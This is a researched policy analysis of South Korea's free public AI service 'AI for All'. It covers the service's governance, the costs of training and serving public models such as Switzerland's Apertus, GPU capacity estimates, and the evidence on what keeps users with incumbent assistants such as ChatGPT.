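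The minimum for Korean models is uncertain. 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*, put it at 80% and wrote that applicants who exceeded it would score higher. According to both reports, foreign models should be the exception.

The "free and unlimited" service has practical limits too. A KT executive said that if demand exceeded its capacity, the company might have to slow the service down, as global companies do (서, 2026, *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용*). The agent can also complete an application only where the government has opened its systems to outside software. Elsewhere it stops partway and sends the user to the existing government app. Completing applications is the feature foreign assistants are least able to copy, but it depends on how quickly other ministries open their systems, which none of the three companies can control.

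### The ministry's aims

The ministry wants to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the gap between people who can afford good AI and those who can't. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), the government's own account, also mentions the strict limits on free versions of foreign services and the risk that their owners will raise prices or withdraw them. President Lee Jae-myung has added national security as a reason, telling the cabinet on December 1 that "Our data should be managed by us" and citing a breach that involved an Anthropic model (AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, 2026). Under the July rules, three private Korean companies will hold the data, rather than the state.

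The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in July that Korea's service would have to be "even better" than foreign ones to draw away users who already pay for them (The Star, *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year*, 2026). On December 1 he told the cabinet that AI for All was almost 90% as good as some foreign paid services, but didn't say what the 90% measured. The next day he promised quality on a par with global companies (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026). If the 90% figure is accurate, AI for All falls short of the standard he set in July for winning over paying users. It could still attract people on limited free versions of other assistants, for whom it would be a free improvement.

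Bae hopes to draw users from foreign services more through the link to public services. He has said that the first priority is an agent with functions that foreign platforms lack. The payment systems Pix and UPI succeeded in a similar way, by meeting a need that private firms had left unmet. But the government is launching before the agent is complete. 송 (2026) reports in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* that Bae expects the finished form only at the end of 2027. Until then, many people will judge AI for All as a chatbot, where it has the least advantage.

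Lee has suggested paying people to use it. He argued that heavier use would make the service smarter, so users should receive a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use it. A payment might persuade people to try a second assistant, but it would also attract some who care only about the money, inflating the user figures. The ministry hasn't adopted the idea.

### How public AI for All is

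The companies own the services and most of the models. The state supplies processors this year and will pay part of the running costs from 2027. It also chose the operators and decided which models they may use and what must be free. Colorado's public option is the most similar of the earlier cases, because there too the state sets the terms and private firms run the service. AI for All counts as public AI if a public body only has to help fund a service and set its rules. It does not meet the stricter definition by Vincent and colleagues, which also requires public bodies to provide the model.

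Apertus is closer to that stricter definition, but elected politicians have less say over it. Public institutions own it and public money covered most of its cost, yet Sanders and Schneier found that its scientists deliberately keep it independent of Swiss politics and don't want to hand over decisions about their project. The team also drafted the charter of principles that guides the model's behaviour. Swiss voters who dislike Apertus have no obvious official to complain to, whereas Korean voters can blame a minister for AI for All. But this independence also protects Apertus from a minister who wants it to give politically convenient answers.

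The Korean ministry can replace operators after a yearly review. Lee Jong-geun, one of the officials in charge, told applicants that it should consider doing so when an operator has very few users. He also said that what users experience matters more than technical tests, and that the number of users may decide which service is best. This gives the companies a strong reason to make their services easy to find and use, but it also rewards them for keeping people online, which Alpha Chat's designers set out to avoid.

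The services have no public users yet. The ministry first planned a public trial for late September, then moved it to October, and by December 1 it had opened the trial only to people involved in the services. Kakao has given the most definite forecast. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company is aiming for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027, about 10% and 19% of the population. KT plans to start from the 48 million existing Daum accounts, but people who opened an account years ago to read email won't necessarily use the AI service. With a launch on December 15, Kakao will have seventeen days to reach its first target. It might succeed, because asking a single question in KakaoTalk is enough to make someone a monthly user. The March 2027 figure will be a better test, because people who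 were only curious will have stopped by then.

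## The cost of training, serving and replacing a public AI model

Each new user of a free AI service such as South Korea's AI for All adds to its costs, whereas each new subscriber to a city broadband network helps repay the network's debt. An AI model has four main costs, only some of which depend on how many people use it.

### Four costs

| Cost | What it pays for | Does it grow with use? |
|---|---|---|
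| Training | Computing time and data to build the model | No |
| Inference | Computing time to answer each request | Yes, almost in proportion |
| Replacement | Updating the model or training a new one | No, but it recurs every year or two |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers, user support | Partly |

Developers train and run models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. They measure computing time in GPU-hours, one GPU running for one hour.

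Training a model, like laying fibre, requires spending money before anyone can use the result, but the cable lasts twenty years or more. If a city spends $36 million on cable, that comes to $1.8 million a year over twenty years. A public laboratory that spends the same amount on a model and has to replace it every two years spends $18 million a year, not counting the cost of answering users' questions.

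A model becomes outdated because its knowledge stops when its training does and because rivals improve. The two-year life is an assumption, but the Swiss team behind Apertus updated the model after less than eleven months, and CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre, promises regular updates in the coming years. An update costs less than a new model. According to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, version 1.5 added 2 trillion tokens of training to the original 15 trillion. If each token took as much computing as in the first run, the update used about 800,000 GPU-hours, or 13% of the first run's total. At about the same time, Liip's city chatbot moved from one OpenAI model to a newer one. Customers of private companies can make such a switch without paying to train the new model, while a public developer has to pay for each improvement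 itself.

Staff were a small part of the cost of Apertus. Sanders and Schneier report that about 20 researchers worked mainly on the model for six months, and about 80 other people gave less time. The core team's work comes to ten person-years, or $2 million at a hypothetical $200,000 a year. A service with millions of users would also need people to handle complaints, security and misuse. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for the public involves many tasks that don't earn researchers publications or promotion. A new cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, may take on some of these tasks.

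### What Apertus cost

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the final training run of the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours. They say this is an underestimate because it leaves out failures and downtime. They think a team with a working system could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The chips would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is only $500,000, so hardware accounts for almost all the cost.

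Schlag estimated the total compute, including experiments, at perhaps 10 million GPU-hours. Sanders and Schneier put the cost at $36 million to $100 million, using what they take to be commercial rates. Their low figure covers only the final run at $6 per GPU-hour, and their high figure covers the total at $10.

Those prices may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3 an hour for the H800, a broadly comparable Nvidia chip. At their prices, Apertus would have cost between $9 million and $30 million. Switzerland already had the computer, so it didn't pay either set of prices. The Swiss AI Initiative receives 10 million GPU-hours a year on the Alps computer, about a tenth of what the machine's nearly 11,000 GPUs could provide. Switzerland gave up the other research that could have used the GPU-hours spent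 on Apertus. A government without such a machine would have to rent or build one.

### Private spending

OpenAI spent around $200 million on the main stage of training GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI's data, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, suggest that the most expensive training run to date cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

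Most of a leading company's development spending goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. Spending has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $109 million a day, more than the highest estimate of Apertus's total cost, though Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers.

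The largest technology companies spend even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. This money buys buildings and equipment that will last for years and serve many customers, so these totals are not the cost of a single model. They show how much spending public bodies must compete with when they buy computing power.

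MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, make a fairer comparison with Apertus. When they went public in January 2026, they had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development, which over a year was $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23% of MiniMax's spending and 12% of Z.ai's, or about $32 million and $27 million, which a rich country could afford.

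The Swiss team used its computing time differently, putting about 60% of its GPU-hours into the final run. The published figures don't show whether the team saved money by relying on what others had published or skipped experiments that would have produced a better model.

### How many people could 256 GPUs serve?

In July 2026 the South Korean government planned to give each operator of AI for All up to 256 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimated how many people that number could serve:

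1. In Nvidia's tests, one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second when it runs Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. So 256 of them produce 2.56 million tokens a second, or about 221 billion a day.
2. People don't spread their questions evenly over the day. If demand at the busiest moment is six times the average, the service can use only a sixth of that capacity over a whole day, or about 36.9 billion tokens.
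3. If each person asks four questions a day and each answer is 500 tokens long, each person uses 2,000 tokens.
4. Dividing 36.9 billion by 2,000 gives about 18.4 million daily users.

The government estimates that 23 million Koreans use generative AI, mostly foreign services, so capacity for 18.4 million looks like plenty. In August the government gave the three operators a total of 512 GPUs, which on the same assumptions could serve 36.9 million people, about 70% of the population. But the operators don't share their GPUs. 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*, reports that the top-ranked group gets 256 and the others 128 each, and that the ministry has kept the ranking secret. Each of the smaller allocations could serve 9.2 million people.

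The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Assumption | Daily users with 256 GPUs | Daily users with 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nam's assumptions | 18.4 million | 36.9 million |
| Peak only three times the average | 36.9 million | 73.7 million |
| Answers of 2,000 tokens | 4.6 million | 9.2 million |
| 1,000 tokens a second from each GPU | 1.8 million | 3.7 million |
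| An agent using 200,000 tokens a day for each person | 184,000 | 369,000 |
| The same agent at 1,000 tokens a second | 18,400 | 36,900 |

The result depends most on the assumed speed of each GPU and the assumed number of tokens each person uses. Either can change it by a factor of ten or more, while reasonable changes to the assumed peak only double or halve it.

The speed assumption is optimistic because it comes from the chip maker's test of a medium-sized model, while some Korean companies are building models with more than 500 billion parameters. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), Branco, Gomes and colleagues at the University of Lisbon measured a much lower speed with a model the size of Llama 3.3. They ran it on ten Nvidia L40 GPUs and simulated 500 people each requesting 100 tokens at the same time. Of these requests, 95% finished within 89 seconds,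 which is about 56 tokens a second per GPU, less than 1% of the B200 figure. The L40 is a much weaker chip, and the team's software isn't designed for many simultaneous users, so the Korean operators should do far better. They are still unlikely to match the chip maker's figure, because operators seldom reach benchmark speeds.

The token count is also low because it covers only the answers. A model must also process the question, the earlier conversation and any documents it looks up. An agent that compares benefits, fills in a form and checks the result repeats this processing many times. The figure of 200,000 tokens a day is hypothetical, but an agent would reach it in twenty steps of 10,000 tokens each.

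Officials seem to be planning for heavier use per person than Nam assumed. According to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the proposed 2027 budget gives AI for All 250 billion won (about $175 million at 2025's average exchange rate). The ministry expects this to be enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and serve 10 million people a day. That is 5,000 people per GPU, compared with 72,000 in Nam's calculation. At Nvidia's test speed and with the same peak, each person could use 28,800 tokens a day, enough for long conversations but not for the agent in the table.

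A service built for six times its average demand pays for capacity that is, on average, five-sixths idle unless it can fill the quiet hours with other work. 최 (2026), in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*, reports that the Korean agency that manages the government's GPUs plans to ask for an explanation when a project uses 20% or less of its allocation for two months, and may then take the chips back. A chatbot with a sixfold peak and no other work to fill the quiet hours would average 17%, which is below that threshold.

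### Cheaper ways to provide a model

The easiest way to save money is to run a smaller model. On the Lisbon team's ten GPUs, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 95% of 100 simultaneous requests within 1.5 seconds, while one with 70 billion took 30 seconds. But the small model's answers were much worse. When both models had a search tool that gave them relevant official pages, the small one still scored only 2.7 to 2.8 out of 5 on questions about Portuguese public services, while the large one scored 4.0 to 4.1.

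Adapting a private company's open-weight model, as Singapore did with SEA-LION, saves most of the cost of training, but the company can stop releasing new models. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be Meta's last Llama model, as the company turns to models it doesn't release. They also note that Llama's licence lets Meta withdraw permission to use the models. Copies already downloaded won't disappear, but a public service that relied on them would need another supplier for the next generation.

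Several countries can share the cost. In Europe, national projects had divided public computing time so finely that none had enough to build a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers. By Schlag's estimate, the Swiss model Apertus used about as much, so pooling has so far given Europe only one more project of that size. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work on OpenEuroLLM, call its models "unremarkable" beside those of the big companies. Each partner also loses some control over which languages and uses come first. Sanders and Schneier add that voters may be reluctant to pay for a model that belongs equally to other countries.

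Donated computing spares a public AI service from paying for that computing for a while. Public AI's free version of Apertus has support from companies, and also receives computing time from the Swiss supercomputing centre and government programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore. Donors can stop at any time, and have no reason to give more just because the number of users has doubled. American public radio stations had a similar problem when donations surged and then began to fall.

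Charging users provides income that grows with use. Public AI says it will explore advertising, usage fees and premium subscriptions. A fee excludes some of the people a public service is meant to reach. Advertising rewards the operator for keeping people online and gives it a reason to favour advertisers in its answers. The rules of AI for All limit advertising and fees to extra features, but on December 1, 2026, President Lee Jae-myung said he would rather charge for the whole service, so that people valued it. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, expects officials to discuss refunding at least the full fee in local currency, a kind of voucher for shops in the user's area. That would raise no money, because the state would return everything the operators collected, but the fee might discourage people who would otherwise sign up and never use the service. 이데일리's *'모두의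 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026), which covers the same cabinet meeting, still describes a free service, so the government hadn't settled the question.

### Can governments keep up?

Some critics think none of these savings can make a public model worthwhile. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". He says governments would have to buy scarce chips and hire scarce engineers at prices set by the richest companies in history, and that politicians would interfere, for example by pushing for data centres in their own districts. Nighohossian was responding to the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for an American public option for AI.

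South Korea's spending supports the claim about the most advanced models. Few governments are trying harder, and its 2027 budget proposal sets aside 5.6 trillion won (about $3.9 billion) for building leading models. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about five weeks. The 16,832 GPUs that the Korean government will have available to distribute in 2027 are equivalent to 23,688 Nvidia B200s, each roughly two and a half times as fast as the older H100. That is a little over 3% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes to OpenAI alone.

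Defenders of public AI reply that most tasks don't need the best model, and that the cost of a good enough one keeps falling. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that methods developed around September 2024, which shift effort to the later stages of training, can cut pretraining compute to about a tenth without making the model worse. Companies that follow the leaders should also need fewer experiments, though Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't. Part of MiniMax's saving may have come from copying. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from, which a public laboratory could hardly do openly.

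The Lisbon experiment tests the "good enough" argument directly. The team adapted Llama 3.3 to Portuguese and compared it with the chatbot on the Portuguese government's website, which a large technology company provides. Their model scored 4.14 out of 5 on direct questions, against 4.02 for the company's, and 3.97 against 4.01 on wordier versions of the same questions. Llama 3.3 itself judged the answers, and it may favour those from a model built on it. The Lisbon chatbot also declined 6% of the questions it should have answered. The close scores still suggest that a public body can match a commercial product on a narrow task when it supplies the right documents, but they don't show that it could match ChatGPT as a general assistant.

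Falling costs help less with a general assistant than with a narrow tool, because people use more computing as it gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing now does about 1.8 times as much of this work. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the supply of tokens is growing three to four times a year and demand about ten times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also describes total spending rising as prices fall. A city that wants a chatbot to explain its parking permits will save money each year, but a government that promises everyone a general assistant has to pay for whatever people come to expect of it.

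South Korea will face this problem in 2027, when it plans to add agents that can book train tickets. Suppose the 10 million daily users in its plan each used 200,000 tokens a day. At Nvidia's test speed, and with peak demand six times the average, the service would need about 14,000 B200s, seven times as many as the ministry expects to rent. If the rest of the budget rose in proportion, the service would cost about 1.7 trillion won a year, nearly a fifth of the ministry's AI budget of 9.4 trillion. At 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, it would need 140,000 GPUs, about six times the computing power that the government will have available to distribute.

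The budget favours building models over running them, with 22 times as much money for leading models as for AI for All. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reports that companies and academics want the government to create early demand for Korean AI as well as pay for its development. If agents became popular, the ministry would have to find much more money, move people to smaller models or break its promise of unlimited use.

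## What keeps people with the AI assistant they already use

South Korea plans for 10 million people a day to use AI for All in 2027. Many of them already use an assistant, usually ChatGPT. Whether they switch will depend partly on how good the new service is and partly on what keeps them with the old one.

### Shares of the main assistants

ChatGPT leads on every common measure, but the size of its lead depends on what one counts.

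| Measure, 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web visits to seven assistants, worldwide, October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| The same, United States, October | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% |
| The same, South Korea, September | 56.5% | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| Share of web and app sessions on six assistants, September | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Monthly users worldwide, mid-2026 | Over 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
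| American adults who ever use it, February | 44% | 24% | 6% |

The first three rows come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's compilation of Similarweb estimates. The fourth comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The user numbers are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in The American Bazaar, and the last row comes from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Web visits exclude phone apps, and a person who opens an app ten times a day adds ten sessions.

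ChatGPT's share of web visits has fallen by about 20 points from 76.5% in February 2025. But it had 6.05 billion visits in October 2026, only 2% fewer than a year earlier, while total visits to the seven assistants grew by 27%. Gemini and Claude accounted for all of that growth. New users and extra use went to rivals, and few people seem to have left ChatGPT.

### Using several assistants, and switching

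In Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps in the second quarter of 2026 regularly used only one, 11% used two and 3% used more. Apptopia, which tracks app use, counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month. People who choose a smaller assistant are more likely to use others too. Figures in Salience imply that about a third of Claude's users also use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

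Apptopia also compared how much time people spent in their old chatbot app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. In three of the four pairs of apps it studied, people kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. People who try a second chatbot may already have been increasing their use of AI, so these figures can't show that the new app caused the changes.

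The clearest case of switching came in March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that Americans' uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at about 200% above average, and that many of these users appeared to move to Claude. Claude's web visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, and were around a billion a month from May to September. Mastodon also gained users suddenly when people were angry with a rival, but it lost most of them within two years. Unlike Mastodon users, people who moved to Claude didn't need their friends or colleagues to move too.

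### South Korea

About half of South Korea's 51 million people used generative AI apps in February 2026, and nearly 23 million of them used ChatGPT, according to estimates by the market research firm WiseApp reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). Other sources give quite different totals.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
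| WiseApp, September 2026 | Monthly users of ChatGPT | 24.7 million |
| Mobile Index, October 2026 | Monthly users of the ChatGPT phone app | 18.76 million |
| Government estimate, 2026 | Users of any generative AI | 23 million |
| Survey of 802 adults, October 2026 | People who have ever used generative AI | 93% |
| Survey by an SK Group marketing company, October 2026 | People who have ever used AI | Over 80% |

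The WiseApp figure comes from ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026), and the Mobile Index figure from Nam's *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea* (2026). The surveys are in 안 and 최's *챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'⋯46% "이젠 검색엔진 덜 쓴다* (2026) and Edaily's *생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'* (2026). Surveys that ask whether someone has ever used AI produce higher totals than monthly counts. But WiseApp and Mobile Index both estimate monthly use, and their September figures still differ by about 6.7 million people. That is more than the 5 million users Kakao hopes to have by the end of December, so anyone comparing AI for All with ChatGPT will need figures from the same firm for both.

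The sources all show that ChatGPT is growing. *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reports that its app had 43.8% more users in October than a year earlier, and that average monthly use per user rose from 110 to 163 minutes. Claude's app grew about fifteenfold, to 2.1 million users. Gemini's use is harder to measure because many people reach it through Google's main app, but 59% of the 802 adults surveyed said they were using it, compared with 61% for ChatGPT.

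Those answers suggest that Koreans use more than one assistant. If 61% use ChatGPT, 59% use Gemini and 7% have never used any, then at least 27% use both. This is compatible with Apptopia's finding about Americans, because the survey also counted occasional use. Koreans also still use search engines. *AI로 묻고 검색으로 확인…챗GPT 이용자 네이버·구글 교차 이용 급증했다* (변, 2026) reports that 16.46 million people used both ChatGPT and Naver in September. That is about nine in ten of Mobile Index's ChatGPT users. 변 attributes the overlap to people checking the assistant's answers for errors.

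The most discouraging Korean figure for AI for All comes from SK Telecom, which leads one of the program's three groups. Its existing assistant, A. (pronounced "A-dot"), had about 1.07 million app users in October, 42.5% fewer than a year before. The number fell even though SK Telecom could already offer the assistant to its phone customers.

### Six possible ties

| Tie | How it might hold someone | Evidence that it does |
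|---|---|---|
| Defaults | The assistant is already on the phone, browser or office software | Strong for search engines, mixed for assistants |
| Habit and brand | People open the app they know and don't look for another | Moderate |
| Customer data | Conversations make the leader's product better | Weak |
| Memory and history | The assistant knows the user's circumstances and past work | Theory only |
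| Bundled subscriptions | Another product's price already includes the assistant | Weak |
| Links to other apps | An agent can act only where other companies let it in | Very little so far |

### Paying people to try another search engine

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, first released in 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested whether people use Google because it is better or because it is the default. Microsoft gave them data from its rival search engine, Bing, and one of the economists had consulted for Google.

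In spring 2024, economists recruited Americans who searched on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months, 96% of whom started as Google users. The economists randomly assigned the Google users to groups.

| Group | What happened | Bing's share of the group's searches at the end |
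|---|---|---|
| Control | They saw unrelated instructions about bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | They chose a default search engine and learned how to set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | They could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for 14 days, then chose again | 22% |
| Default change | They could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days, with no reminder afterwards | About 40% |

Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect, because nearly all of them chose Google. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users who switched for $10, 33% stayed with Bing when they chose again two weeks later, without payment. Two-thirds of those who stayed and answered a later survey said Bing was better than they had expected.

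More people stayed with Bing in the group whose default was changed. In the survey, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Defaults therefore kept inattentive people from switching and kept Google users from finding out what Bing was like.

Allcott and colleagues then estimated that if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would keep about three-quarters, so it leads mostly because people prefer it. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would be stuck with a search engine they liked less.

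For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, putting the least relevant first. They rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. People may prefer a search engine without reacting much to moderate differences in the quality of its results.

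### Do defaults work for assistants?

The experiment's results apply only partly to AI assistants. Its participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and they used desktop computers, where changing a default may be easier than on a phone. A browser also sends every search typed into its address bar to one company, whereas most people who use ChatGPT open it deliberately. ChatGPT became the leading assistant without being the default on any major phone or office program.

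Being preinstalled isn't enough to make an AI assistant's app grow. Microsoft's Copilot comes with Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office software, and 17% of American adults have used it. Its 0.7% share of web visits understates its use, since most people use it inside other Microsoft products. But the Microsoft 365 Copilot app also lost 31% of its American monthly users between June 2025 and May 2026, while ChatGPT's app gained 87%.

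According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Gemini's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps in the United States rose from about 13% to 25% in the six months to February 2026, which Apptopia attributes to its place in Android and Google's search engine. Google also improved the model in those months, which may explain part of the rise. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison between two Google products. Use of the AI summaries that appear automatically above search results kept growing, while use of AI Mode, which people have to select, levelled off.

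A trial also helps a product only if it is better than people expect. Bing gained because Google users had underestimated it. Paying more people to try the first version of Apertus, which disappointed its early users, would probably have led to more complaints. AI for All may do better if its models are as close in quality to foreign paid services as the science minister says.

Bundled subscriptions do less than defaults to keep people with an assistant, at least in Korea, because only about one in four people in the survey Edaily reports pays for AI. Those who pay spend an average of 36,000 won (about $25) a month, so a free service of similar quality would save them money. People who get an assistant in a package with storage or office software would save nothing by leaving the assistant, but Copilot's decline suggests that such packages don't make people use it. Companies have even less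 reason to stay with one supplier. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed business leaders and found that firms were using several AI suppliers at once, probably to avoid depending on any one of them.

### When customer data protects the leader

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models companies that improve their products by learning from customers. The company with more customers gets more data, which makes its product better and attracts more customers. A company may also charge less now to gain customers, because learning from them will improve its product and give it an advantage later.

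Whether a rival can catch up depends on how much a company learns from each additional conversation. Suppose the leader has had 100 million conversations and a newcomer 10 million, and the leader's data makes its assistant worth $10 a month more to each user. If every conversation adds the same value, the newcomer's data adds only $1 a month, so the newcomer is $9 behind. If later conversations add less, the first 10 million might already be worth $9, leaving a gap of $1.

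Search data seems to follow the second pattern. Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Bing had all of Google's data on searches and clicks, the share of its results pages that get a click would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their study more speculative than the rest. Asoni and colleagues say that learning from conversations is harder than learning from clicks, because a click is a simpler signal. Three of the four economists on that paper had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, so they had some reason to see the market as open.

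Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give further conditions under which data stops protecting the leader, and several of them fit AI assistants:

- Rivals can copy an improvement they can see. An assistant's answers are visible to anyone who asks, so a competitor can train its own model on them, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.
- Rivals can get similar data elsewhere, for example by buying it or using public collections.
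- The data may go out of date. A record of the mistakes an old model made is less useful once a new model no longer makes them.
- A newcomer with a lot still to learn gains more from each extra user, so it can afford to pay more to attract them. President Lee Jae-myung's proposed "data dividend" for users of AI for All would be a payment of this kind.

Data protects a market leader when rare cases matter. Hagiu and Wright use the example of a self-driving car in a dust storm, which a small company's cars may never have encountered. An assistant that fills in tax forms or checks medicines for dangerous combinations has a similar problem, since most of the value lies in getting the last few per cent of cases right. This disadvantage would be greatest for a public model that aims to act for people as well as answer their questions.

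### What the assistant remembers

A person's data can also improve a product for that person alone, which Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. This doesn't help a company win new customers, but it gives existing ones a reason to stay. An assistant that remembers someone's allergies, writing style and unfinished projects can give that person better answers than a slightly better model without that information.

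None of the usage figures separates the effect of memory from ordinary habit. Apptopia found that people spent more time in their old app after trying a new one, which could be due to memory or to disappointment with the new app. How much memory matters probably depends on what people use the assistant for. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Nest, an early maker of smart thermostats, which couldn't keep competitors out because a thermostat learns a household's preferences so quickly. A person can explain their diet and job to a new assistant just as quickly, but explaining two years of work on a legal dispute or a novel would take much longer unless they can take the records along.

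### Habit, brand and other apps

Koreans' growing use of ChatGPT fits the idea that habit keeps people with an assistant. WiseApp found that the number of people using generative AI apps rose by 19% in the year to September 2026, while the total time they spent rose by 64%, or about 38% per person. A person who opens the same app several times a day is unlikely to compare it with others each time. But these assistants also improved during the year, which could explain the extra use, so the figures are only moderate evidence of habit. Despite ChatGPT's brand, people uninstalled it in March 2026, when they had both a strong reason to leave and a good alternative.

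Links to other apps may become the strongest reason people stay with an assistant, though there is little evidence yet. An agent that books a train or orders groceries needs the cooperation of the railway or the shop, and a large company can work with some assistants and refuse others. Huang reports that AI assistants account for more than 1.5% of visits to the websites of Walmart and Target, which have connected with them, and a smaller share at Amazon, which limits their access. If shops and banks connect first to the most popular assistants, people will have more reason to use those assistants, and smaller ones will fall behind. This would be an indirect network effect like the one that gave Munich trouble with its specialist software. Asoni and colleagues also think that network effects could appear once companies build AI into platforms that connect different groups of users.

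### Lock-in or quality?

People are much less tied to an AI assistant than to a social network. In the earlier example of a city's messaging app, nobody moved first because the private app's 1,000 users made it worth $20 a month more to each of them. An assistant is about as useful to its first user as to its millionth, so that $20 wouldn't apply. The first person to move would then trade features worth $10 for features worth $14, lose $3 to the trouble of switching, and come out $1 ahead even if nobody else moved.

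Low quality holds back existing public models more than lock-in to other assistants does. Neither default placement nor marketing would keep people using a general assistant as far behind the leading ones as Apertus, Switzerland's public model. Public models for narrower tasks, such as translating between Switzerland's languages, trail the leaders by less or not at all.

Matching the leader would not be enough to win most of the market. A third of the people who were paid $10 to try Bing kept using it, yet Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing would have only 24% of the market even if every user knew its quality and could switch freely. People with no particular reason to switch tend to stay, even when switching is easy. A free public assistant would save most Koreans nothing, because three-quarters of them already pay nothing. Asoni and colleagues argued in 2025 that newcomers could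 undercut the leaders because AI models weren't free. Free versions funded by advertising have since weakened that argument, and Similarweb found ads in about 26% of ChatGPT's responses.

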